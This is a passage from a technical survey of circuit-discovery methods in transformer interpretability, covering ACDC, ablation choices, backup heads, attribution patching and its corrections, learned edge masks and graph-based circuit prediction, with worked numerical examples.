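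The 28% result means that the edge from the previous-token head to the induction heads, which is easy to find in the weights, is far from a full description of what the induction heads use. It does not refute the standard account. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss over every token of ordinary web text, so changes in opposite directions could not cancel.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of the model, so nobody can test them all in a large one. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate single paths and search for the important ones. For a path from a through b to c, they calculate how removing it changes each message in turn:

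Δₐ = −fₐ(xₐ)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δₐ) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

Here fₐ(xₐ) is a's normal output, and Δ_b is the resulting change in b's output. Only c receives this change, whereas in an ordinary edge test every component that reads from b would receive it. The search starts at the output and extends a partial path backwards only if the path's effect exceeds a threshold. It recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the IOI circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. The search assumes that no extension of a partial path has a larger effect than the partial path itself. This can fail if two extensions have opposite effects, because they offset each other in the partial path's combined effect.

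### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC. It starts with the complete graph and removes edges:

1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. Take the first node and go through its incoming edges one by one.
3. Replace the signal on the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, keep all earlier replacements in place, and run the model.
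4. If the model's predictions get worse by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the next node until none remain.

The usual measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If G is the full model and H the current graph, ACDC removes an edge e when

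D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

With the backward order, researchers don't need to prune dead ends separately. Once a head has lost all its outgoing edges, changing its inputs cannot affect the output, so all its incoming edges fall below the threshold too.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on several tasks, including Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts use a starting year that ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it.

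The 68 edges that ACDC recovered are about a quarter of the 262 in the version of the hand-made circuit that Conmy and colleagues used as the reference. ACDC found them using one threshold and one measure, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. Over a range of thresholds, that measure gave an area under the curve of 0.46, while KL divergence gave 0.85. An area of 1 means perfect separation of circuit edges from other edges, and 0.5 is chance. Conmy and colleagues calculate these areas pessimistically, but the gap between the measures is large.

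### Why order and threshold matter

ACDC judges each edge in a model that it has already altered, so the result can depend on which edges it visits first. Suppose heads P and Q send the same information to a receiver, which needs it from only one of them. The numbers are invented:

| Edges removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| P only | 0.11 |
| Q only | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.90 |

With τ = 0.05, ACDC removes P's edge if it visits P first, because the divergence rises by only 0.01. Removing Q's edge would then add 0.79, so Q's edge stays. If it visits Q first, it removes Q's edge and keeps P's. With τ = 0.005 it keeps both edges in either order, and with τ = 1 it removes both. Conmy and colleagues visit later layers first and, within a layer, heads with higher numbers first. They report one case in which the order changed their results.

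The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. Twenty removals that each add 0.04 would all pass at τ = 0.05 and together raise the divergence by 0.8. On a task where a small model completes Python documentation strings, ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 edges at τ = 0.005, with a divergence of 0.33. At τ = 0.095, it kept 34 edges, with a divergence of 1.2.

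On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a graph with nine heads, all from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. A threshold of about 0.004 gave a graph with 443 edges, which also included the heads that work against the correct answer and some heads that are not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues count the latter as errors, though some could be real parts of the mechanism that the manual search missed.

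The choice of measure determines whether ACDC can find heads that work against the correct answer. Cutting such a head's connection to the output increases the logit difference, so if ACDC is set to keep the logit difference high, it discards the edge. KL divergence rises whenever the predictions move away from the original model's, in either direction, so ACDC can detect these heads when it uses KL divergence, but in practice it did so only at very small thresholds.

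### What to put in place of the signal

In all these methods, the researcher also has to choose a replacement for the sender's output.

| Replacement | What the receiver gets | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the sender | Does the model need any output from the sender here? |
| Mean | The sender's average output over a set of prompts | Does it need the part that varies across those prompts? |
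| Resampled | The sender's output on another prompt of the same kind | Does the output have to match the current prompt? |
| Corrupted | The sender's output on a prompt that lacks one detail | Does the model need that detail from the sender? |
| Optimal | The constant that minimises the average loss | How well can the model do if the sender's output cannot vary? |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose a head writes 9 or 11 along some direction, depending on which name repeats. The difference of 2 carries the information, but zeroing the head also removes a constant of about 10 that later components may rely on. The test could then show a large effect even if no later component uses the difference. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and suspected this was the cause.

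Using the mean preserves the constant, but the result depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain that information. Wang and colleagues averaged over their corrupted sentences instead. The head may also never produce the mean value on a real prompt, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues prefer to use activations from another prompt.

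Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimises the altered model's expected loss. By definition, this loss can't be higher than with zero or the mean on the same data. Optimal ablation is therefore better than those constants at separating the harm of losing information from the harm of inserting an unsuitable constant. Li and Janson report that it leads to smaller circuits with lower loss. Its drawback is that it requires fitting the constants.

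The choice between corrupted activations and zeros as replacements can change a graph considerably. On the Python task, ACDC with the logit difference and τ = 0.067 kept 98 edges and reached a divergence of 0.67 when it used corrupted activations. With zeros, it kept 177 edges but had a worse divergence of 3.35. On an induction task, zeros generally gave better results than corrupted activations, and Conmy and colleagues were unsure why.

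"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" also tests ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. It did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs, even with randomised position embeddings in those inputs. Without the randomisation, ACDC found none of the components that depend only on position, because a token's position was the same in both runs. Swapping one prompt's activations for another's does not detect edges that carry information the two prompts share.

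### Backup heads

Redundancy can hide an edge even when the prompts and replacement values are suitable. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over. Head 10.7, which normally works against the correct answer, began to support it.

Yet patching the direct path from the name movers to the output had large effects. The results differ because path patching held the other heads at their clean outputs, while the knockout experiment let those outputs change when the name movers were removed. The edges from the name movers to the output are therefore real, but the model depends on them less than their direct effects suggest. Edges from the backup heads look weak in the intact model, so their direct effects there understate how much the model can depend on them.

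Both problems can affect an edge from an inhibition head to the queries of a name mover. Path patching changes the queries and then lets all later heads recompute, so backup heads in later layers could offset part of the damage and make the measured effect too small.

Wang and colleagues also removed the same sets of heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were close for random sets and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched for sets that would produce a large gap, they found some for which the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's normal value. Their circuit therefore omits connections that matter when certain heads are removed, even though it includes the backup heads.

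### AND and OR connections

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of redundancy in terms of logic gates. In an AND connection, the receiver works only if it gets all its signals. In an OR connection, any one signal is enough. In what the paper calls an ADDER connection, each signal contributes its own share.

A researcher can test these connections in two directions. One can start with the clean prompt and replace a signal with its corrupted value, or start with the corrupted prompt and restore a signal to its clean value. Papers often call these noising and denoising. For a receiver with two senders, the expected results are:

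| Connection | Remove one signal from the clean run | Restore one signal in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Receiver fails | No recovery |
| OR | No change | Receiver recovers |
| ADDER | Partial loss | Partial recovery |

Path patching and ACDC, as described so far, remove signals, so they are good at finding AND connections but may miss OR connections. Methods that restore signals may miss AND connections instead. ACDC usually finds one edge of an OR connection, as with heads P and Q, because the last remaining signal becomes essential once ACDC has removed the others. That one edge is enough for the circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour, so a faithfulness test will not detect the missing edge.

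Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the graphs. They classify an edge as AND if only the removal search finds it, as OR if only the restoration search does, and as ADDER if both do. To check these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is unsurprising because an edge with a large effect would not have been labeled OR. The two-edge results are more informative, since removing a second AND edge did little further damage while removing a second ADDER edge did a lot, as expected from the definitions.

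The labels depend on the sizes of the two graphs. If the removal search keeps many more edges than the restoration search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger graph and be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of edges in both graphs. Real connections may also fall between the three types, for example if one signal can replace most but not all of another. Patching signals together would test such cases directly, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional sender.

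### Edges at particular token positions

ACDC usually keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, which can merge different functions. In the Python task, one head does two jobs at two different positions, and the ACDC graph could not show them separately.

Adding up an edge's effects over positions can also distort its importance. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
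|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single position, but it ranks last because its positive and negative effects cancel. Edge C ranks above B, although its effect at any one position is a third of B's. Taking absolute values before summing would correct A's ranking but not the order of B and C.

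*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measures both problems on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, using gradient estimates of the edge effects. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% changed when the ranking used absolute values at each position instead of letting effects cancel within a prompt. Ranking edges by their largest effect at one position, rather than by the sum of absolute effects, changed 17.5%. Rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by less than 4%, so sampling noise explains little of these changes.

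These figures show that the rankings differ, but not which is better. The stronger evidence comes from the Greater-Than task, where circuits with separate edges for each position matched the full model about as well as ordinary circuits did, while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

A graph with positions also needs edges that cross from one position to another inside an attention head. When a head at position 5 attends to position 2, it uses the query at 5 and the key and value at 2. Replacing the key at 2 also changes the attention to every other position, because the weights must sum to one.

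Averaging over examples is harder when prompts differ in length, because position 5 may be a verb in one prompt and a name in another. The method therefore divides prompts into labelled spans, which together form a "schema". The subject "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can then count as the same position. The method still adds up signed effects within a span, so positive and negative effects can cancel when a span contains several tokens.

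### Measuring the change in another component

The methods so far judge a connection by its effect on the model's output. Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, instead removes one component and measures how much another component's output changes. If Oⱼ is the normal output of component j, and Oⱼ′ is its output after setting component i to zero, the weight of the edge from i to j is

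wᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(Oⱼ, Oⱼ′)

If the two outputs point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the weight is zero. An edge exists if the cosine is below a threshold τ. Most of the detailed results use τ = 0.7, so an edge requires the output to turn by more than about 46 degrees.

The formula does not account for the size of the output. If removing i halves j's output without changing its direction, the edge has a weight of zero, even though later components receive a much weaker signal from j.

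The edges also differ from those in path patching because they include indirect influence. Setting i to zero changes the input of every later component, so i can have an edge to j even if its whole effect on j passes through a third component. The effect is measured only at j, so an edge may reflect a change that has no effect on the model's answer.

Rocchetti applied this rule to 143 training checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a model with six layers of four heads. The prompt was a passage about the Dursley family that ended in "The Durs", which the model should continue with "ley". The number of nodes and edges rose quickly during roughly the first 20,000 training steps, along with the logit of the correct token. Some connections then disappeared, and the graph shrank again between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps. The edge weights became more uneven over training, with a few strong edges and many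 weak ones.

Rocchetti also looked for components with many strong outgoing or incoming edges. After about 10,000 steps, the embedding and the first MLP were consistently among the strongest senders. The main receivers changed several times, and heads in layer 3 became prominent after about 80,000 steps. Rocchetti interprets these changes as the model exploring many pathways before settling on more efficient ones.

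That interpretation goes further than the data allow. All the graphs come from one prompt, and Rocchetti acknowledges that their structure probably depends on it. The passage is also the opening of a famous novel, so the model might complete the name partly from memory. The embedding's prominence is expected with this method, because setting the embedding to zero removes almost all information about the text. Telling which changes reflect learning in general would require comparing the results with those from other prompts and replacement values.

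## Edges estimated with gradients or learned as masks

Testing edges one at a time by replacing their signals requires running the model for each edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Gradient methods estimate the effect of every replacement from a few runs. Mask methods put a switch on every edge and train all the switches together until a small subgraph remains that still performs the task.

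### Edge attribution patching

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Multiplying this rate by the size of a change in the activation estimates the effect on the output. Neel Nanda proposed this shortcut for nodes and called it attribution patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended it to edges as edge attribution patching (EAP).

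Let M be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let xᵥ be what receiver v reads on the clean prompt. Sender u writes a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. Path patching changes the receiver's input by a′ − a and reruns the model. EAP uses a first-order Taylor approximation instead:

change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂xᵥ

The gradient comes from the clean run. The score is large only if the sender's output differs between the two prompts and the difference lies along a direction to which the receiver and the later components are sensitive.

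In a linear network, the estimate is exact. In the earlier example of heads A and B, the corrupted prompt lowered A's output by 2, and B multiplied what it received by 1.5. The gradient is 1.5 at B's input and 1 at the output, so EAP gives −2 × 1.5 = −3 for the edge from A to B and −2 × 1 = −2 for the edge from A to the output, the same values as path patching.

A few passes are enough to score every edge because a receiver's input is a sum with one term for each incoming edge. Increasing any term increases the sum by the same amount, so all edges into a receiver share one gradient. A backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, computes this gradient for every receiver. In GPT-2 small, two forward passes give the clean and corrupted outputs of all 157 senders. One backward pass gives the gradients at 445 inputs: three for each head, one for each MLP and one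 for the final output. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is then a dot product.

Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k. The signs, which this ranking ignores, differed by type of head on the IOI task. Edges from the name movers mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference. Edges from the heads that work against the correct answer mostly had positive scores, and the scores of edges from induction heads and inhibition heads centred on zero.

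Ranking edges separately can leave dead ends in the circuit, because the top k may include an edge into a head but none of the edges out of it. Selecting edges backwards from the output, as ACDC does, avoids this.

EAP also cannot use the KL divergence from the clean model as its output measure. That divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures, such as the logit difference.

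### Flat regions and averaged gradients

Suppose the output in the example with heads A and B cannot rise above 4. The clean sum is 5, so a small change in either head's signal has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and EAP scores both edges at zero, although replacing the signals one at a time would change the output by −1 and −2.

Attention weights can behave in much the same way. If only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the dot product between that key and the query, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Call the attention weight

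σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is the token's score relative to the others. If z is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is 0.0025 × −12 = −0.03. A head that attends almost entirely to one token can therefore look unimportant, since a small change would not move its attention even though the full change does.

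Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem with EAP-IG, which averages gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The name refers to integrated gradients, an older attribution method. Five evenly spaced points are enough for the sigmoid:

| z | 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.0025 | 0.0259 | 0.1779 | 0.1779 | 0.0259 |

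The average slope is 0.082, so the estimate is 0.082 × −12 = −0.98. Using fewer points can give a misleading estimate. Averaging the slopes at 6 and 0 gives −1.51, and averaging those at 6, 2 and −2 gives −0.85.

The EAP-IG score for an edge is

(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂xᵥ

where the sum runs over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings. Moving each edge's signal along its own path would need separate runs for every edge. EAP-IG moves the whole input instead, so the same m runs serve all the edges. The drawback is that the rest of the model also shifts towards its corrupted state, so the average gradient is not exactly the one that would apply if only a single signal changed.

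Weighted averages of embeddings may also be unusual inputs. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues looked at edges whose effects EAP had greatly overestimated. These edges came from the embedding, and their effect rose steeply and then levelled off as the signal moved towards its corrupted value. Syed and colleagues suspected that the model responds abnormally to averaged embeddings. EAP-IG takes its gradients at similar averages, so it may have some of the same problem.

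EAP-IG can use KL divergence, because the gradient is generally not zero away from the clean input. This helps with tasks that have no single pair of right and wrong answers. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Patching* that the score then doesn't show whether a shift in probability favours the correct answer, because KL divergence penalises any shift.

### Corrections for attention and for cancellation

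AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, corrects the attention problem more directly. It computes the new attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. If αⱼ is a query's clean attention weight on position j, and αⱼ′ is the weight after replacing the query with its corrupted value, the estimated effect is

Σⱼ (αⱼ′ − αⱼ) × ∂M/∂αⱼ

In the sigmoid example, this correction uses the true change of −0.995, where attribution patching would use −0.03. A similar calculation handles the keys. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, attribution patching ranked some important attention nodes too low, and this correction accounted for most of the reduction in their number.

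A second kind of error arises when a node affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a node's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect through a later layer is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* reduces this error with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute estimates. With 12 layers, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00, dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 because dropping the node's own layer always removes the direct effect. This gives 1.10 / 11 = 0.10, which happens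 to equal the true effect here.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the gains for the three MLP nodes that improved most under GradDrop. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

They use the estimates as a filter, then patch the highest-ranked nodes to confirm them. This removes nodes that the filter ranked too high, but it doesn't recover important nodes that the filter ranked too low, which are the ones both corrections target. They also patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to put a statistical bound on the size of any effects they have missed.

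AtP\* scores nodes but not edges, and it treats each head's queries and keys as separate nodes. The query correction would take more computation for edges, because each sender changes the query differently and the attention weights would have to be computed separately for each one.

### Curvature in the rest of the model

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error in attribution patching to the network after the patched component. Let δ be the change in an activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that activation. Then

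true change = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One more backward pass gives the second without computing the whole of H. Zhang and Wang also use the second term to judge how far to trust the first:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

Curvature has little effect on the estimate if R is small, but if R is near 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it.

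In the sigmoid example, the second term is −0.18, about six times the first, so R correctly indicates a problem. But adding the second term only improves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, because the change is too large for a single correction. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.991, close to the true value of −0.995.

Zhang and Wang tested the method on attention heads and neurons. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

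| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

A single correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the changes in activation were unusually large. On factual recall, most of the error remained after five corrected steps.

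For example, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, the previous-token head in the IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest effect under actual patching but ranked 27th under attribution patching, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads by attribution would have left it out. Its R was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

R is useful as a general warning sign but not very precise. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

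Zhang and Wang also argue that local corrections such as AtP\* are incomplete. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and that the two hardly correlated. Correcting for a neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%. These results are good evidence against correcting only for a neuron's own curvature, but they don't show how well AtP\* works, because AtP\* recomputes attention weights instead and Zhang and Wang left it out of their comparison.

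### Replacing the ordinary gradient

Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a part from a chosen component and a part from everything else, then carries both parts through the model. Linear steps preserve this split exactly, but non-linear steps need a rule for dividing their output. For example, if a ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, receives 3 from the chosen component and −2 from the rest, it outputs 1, and there is no unique way to credit that 1 to the two sources.

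Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. They calculated the contribution of every node, including heads at particular token positions, and pruned the nodes that contributed little. Across the IOI, Greater-Than and Python tasks, the method distinguished components of the hand-made circuits from other components with an average area under the curve of 97%. Each score measures a node's contribution under the method's rules for non-linear steps and doesn't predict the effect of a particular replacement.

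Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes a network's output backwards among its components (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, *RelP*, 2025). For an activation function f, one rule uses the ratio f(x)/x instead of the slope. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, has a minimum near x = −0.75, where the slope is zero and an ordinary gradient passes nothing back. The ratio there is about 0.23, so RelP still passes some relevance back.

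RelP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, its scores correlated with actual patching effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. This is an extreme case, and the paper reports the clearest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A ratio can be misleading if a small change matters but the total output does not.

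*Beyond Patching* does without corrupted prompts. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, whereas the methods above use gradients with respect to activations:

1. Write 100 instances of a task with five paraphrases of each, and average the gradients over the paraphrases.
2. In each layer, collect the 100 averaged gradients for the attention heads and find their main shared directions with a singular value decomposition. Do the same for the MLP.
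3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of these directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients in its layer point the same way.

The consistency is 1 if all 100 gradients have the same direction and about 0.1 if their directions are random. The idea is that gradients for different wordings of a sentence should share what the task requires and differ in what depends only on the wording.

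On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the published 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's. Over the full ranking, the method had an average precision of 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP methods and about 0.18 by chance. It scored below the EAP methods mostly because it ranked induction heads and heads that detect repeated tokens lower. In Pythia-160M it matched the EAP methods on some tasks but needed more heads on others.

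The method does not need matched clean and corrupted prompts, but it still needs a metric that compares right and wrong answers. It scores each head using only the head's value and output matrices, so the score leaves out the weights that determine where the head attends. It ranks heads and MLP matrices but does not identify edges between them.

### Learning a mask over the edges

All the estimates above score edges or nodes one by one. A learned mask evaluates a whole subgraph. Each edge e has a gate zₑ between 0 and 1, and the receiver gets a mixture of the sender's clean and corrupted outputs:

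signal = zₑa + (1 − zₑ)a′

An open gate passes the clean signal, and a closed gate passes the corrupted one. Training adjusts the gates while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss has one term for the damage to the model's predictions and another for the number of open gates:

loss = D(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ zₑ

where D is usually the KL divergence. A higher λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the researcher rounds each gate to 0 or 1.

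Rounding can break a circuit that worked during training. Suppose two senders carry the same signal and both gates settle at 0.4. Together they give the receiver most of the signal it needs, but rounding sets both gates to 0 and removes the signal entirely. Mask methods therefore usually draw each gate from a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly 0 and 1, which pushes the gates towards those values during training.

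*Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to edges. On standard tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits had less than half as many edges as those from earlier methods and matched the full model equally well. The method also recovered the exact circuits of two transformers compiled from known programs.

Edge Pruning also scales to CodeLlama-13B, where it found one circuit for prompts that gave an instruction and another for prompts that gave examples. Both circuits matched the full model's performance with more than 99.96% of the edges removed, and they overlapped substantially. Applying the counting formulas for GPT-2 small to CodeLlama-13B gives about 3.9 million edges, so each circuit kept fewer than about 1,600.

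A small circuit that works need not be the only one. In the earlier ACDC example, the receiver needed a signal from only one of heads P and Q. Adding a penalty of λ per edge to the KL divergences in that example gives these losses:

| Edges kept | Loss | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 + 2λ | 0.30 |
| Either one | 0.11 + λ | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For any λ between 0.01 and 0.79, the best mask keeps one edge and drops the other, and the loss is the same whether it keeps P or Q. Which edge it keeps may depend on the starting values or the random samples. An edge in a learned mask therefore belongs to one subgraph sufficient for the task, but the full model may still use connections that the mask drops.

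An EAP edge supports a different claim, that a small change in its signal would alter the output while the rest of the model stays intact. The output hardly changes when only the signal on P or only the signal on Q changes, so EAP could score both edges near zero and miss them, where a mask would keep one.

DiscoGP, by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), uses a loss term that requires the circuit to perform the task and adds a second that requires the rest of the model to fail at it. In the example, a mask that kept only P would leave Q in the rest of the model, which might still succeed through Q. The second term therefore favours keeping both edges. DiscoGP also learns gates for individual weights, so its circuits can contain only part of a head. A circuit that satisfies both terms is more complete, but the result depends on how strongly the researcher weights each term against the penalty on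 size.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two approaches to save time. It uses EAP to discard edges that look unimportant, then trains a mask on the rest. On IOI, this kept inhibition heads that EAP alone removed when producing a very small circuit. The first stage has to discard edges cautiously, because a discarded edge has no gate and training cannot recover it. Flat regions can cause EAP to wrongly discard edges into a head's queries and keys.

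### Interactions between two edges

The trouble with P and Q is that one score per edge cannot describe a joint effect. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define the interaction between two edges as the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects:

I(e₁, e₂) = Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

For P and Q, removing either edge raises the KL divergence by 0.01 and removing both raises it by 0.80, so the interaction is 0.80 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.78. In an AND connection, where the receiver needs both signals, removing either edge might raise the divergence by 0.80, and removing the other as well might add nothing, so the interaction would be 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.80 = −0.80. The sign distinguishes the two cases. However, because KL divergence is non-linear, even signals with separate functions can show some interaction.

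When both edges enter the same input of a receiver and the changes are small, Tan and colleagues show that

I(e₁, e₂) ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the two signals, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input. EAP has no second derivatives, so it implicitly treats every interaction as zero. The correction by Zhang and Wang has the same mathematical form, but it pairs a component's change with itself and leaves out pairs of different components.

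Mapping interactions takes a lot of computation because there are so many pairs of edges. In GPT-2 small, the query input of a single head in the last layer has 144 incoming edges and therefore 10,296 pairs. The approximation can also fail for redundant signals. If the receiver is already saturated on the clean prompt, the curvature there may be close to zero, as the slope was for the sigmoid, even though removing both signals would have a large effect. The definition still works in that case, but applying it requires patching both edges together.

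### Predicting edges from known circuits

Because of these interactions, Tan and colleagues predict circuits with a graph neural network, which updates its description of each part of a graph using information from neighbouring parts. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains one predictor on many models whose circuits are known, then applies it to new models.

The predictor receives the clean and corrupted signals on each edge, along with gradients from the clean run. In the selected version, every edge of the circuit graph becomes a node in a second graph, and two nodes connect if one edge leads into the other. The predictor passes information along these connections and scores how likely each edge is to belong to the circuit. An edge's score can therefore depend on the edges around it.

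Circuits are rarely known in ordinary language models, so Tan and colleagues used small transformers trained to run known programs. They trained their method on 25 model-task pairs and tested it on 16 others, excluding from the test set any pairs whose programs or circuits were similar to those used in training. The median area under the curve was 0.946, and 0.926 when edges exchanged no information. EAP-IG had a higher median without training on known circuits.

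These areas overstate how accurate the resulting graphs are. The median circuit contained only 5.7% of the candidate edges, so even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong edges. When the predicted circuit was limited to as many edges as the true one, the median precision was 0.534 and the median recall 0.462, so about half the predicted edges were correct and more than half the true ones were missing. Removing the exchange of information lowered these figures to 0.381 and 0.300. The exchange therefore seems to matter more for the final graph than the two areas suggest. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that interactions between edges are the reason the exchange helps.

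They also trained a mask, adapted from a method called PGExplainer, in which a small network calculates each gate from the weights that connect the sender and receiver, so the gates are not independent parameters. The network learns from the model's output and needs no known circuits, although the researchers used some to choose its settings. The mask's median area was 0.950.

The comparison also shows that methods can be about equally good at recovering a known circuit but differ in how well they preserve the model's behaviour. Graph Circuit Learning and an older mask method, Subnetwork Probing, identified the known edges about equally well, with average precisions of 0.489 and 0.509. On a measure of how well the model still performs as the circuit grows, where 1 would be a perfect match, Graph Circuit Learning, which trains its predictor only to label edges, scored 0.820. Subnetwork Probing,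 which trains its mask to preserve behaviour, scored 0.952.

It is unclear how well the predictor would transfer to a language model. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges, less than a twentieth of the number in GPT-2 small, and none of the models had normalisation layers.

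## Edges computed from contributions within one forward pass

When a transformer processes a prompt, each component's input is a sum of vectors written by earlier components. Any quantity that depends linearly on this input splits into one term per earlier component, and each term can serve as the weight of an edge. The researcher runs the model once, stores the activations and computes the terms from them, without replacing any activations. Composition scores use only the model's weights, whereas contributions also use the activations, so they measure what a component read from an earlier one on a particular prompt.

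### Splitting an attention score

An attention score depends on two inputs, the vector at the query position and the vector at the key position. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the QK matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 2. Heads A and B write (2, 0) and (1, 1) at the query position, so the query input is (3, 1). At the key position, head C writes (3, 0) and the token embedding is (0, −1), so the key input is (3, −1). The score is 3 × 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) × 2 = 7. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of sources:

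| Query source | Key source: head C | Key source: embedding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Head B | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | −2 | 7 |

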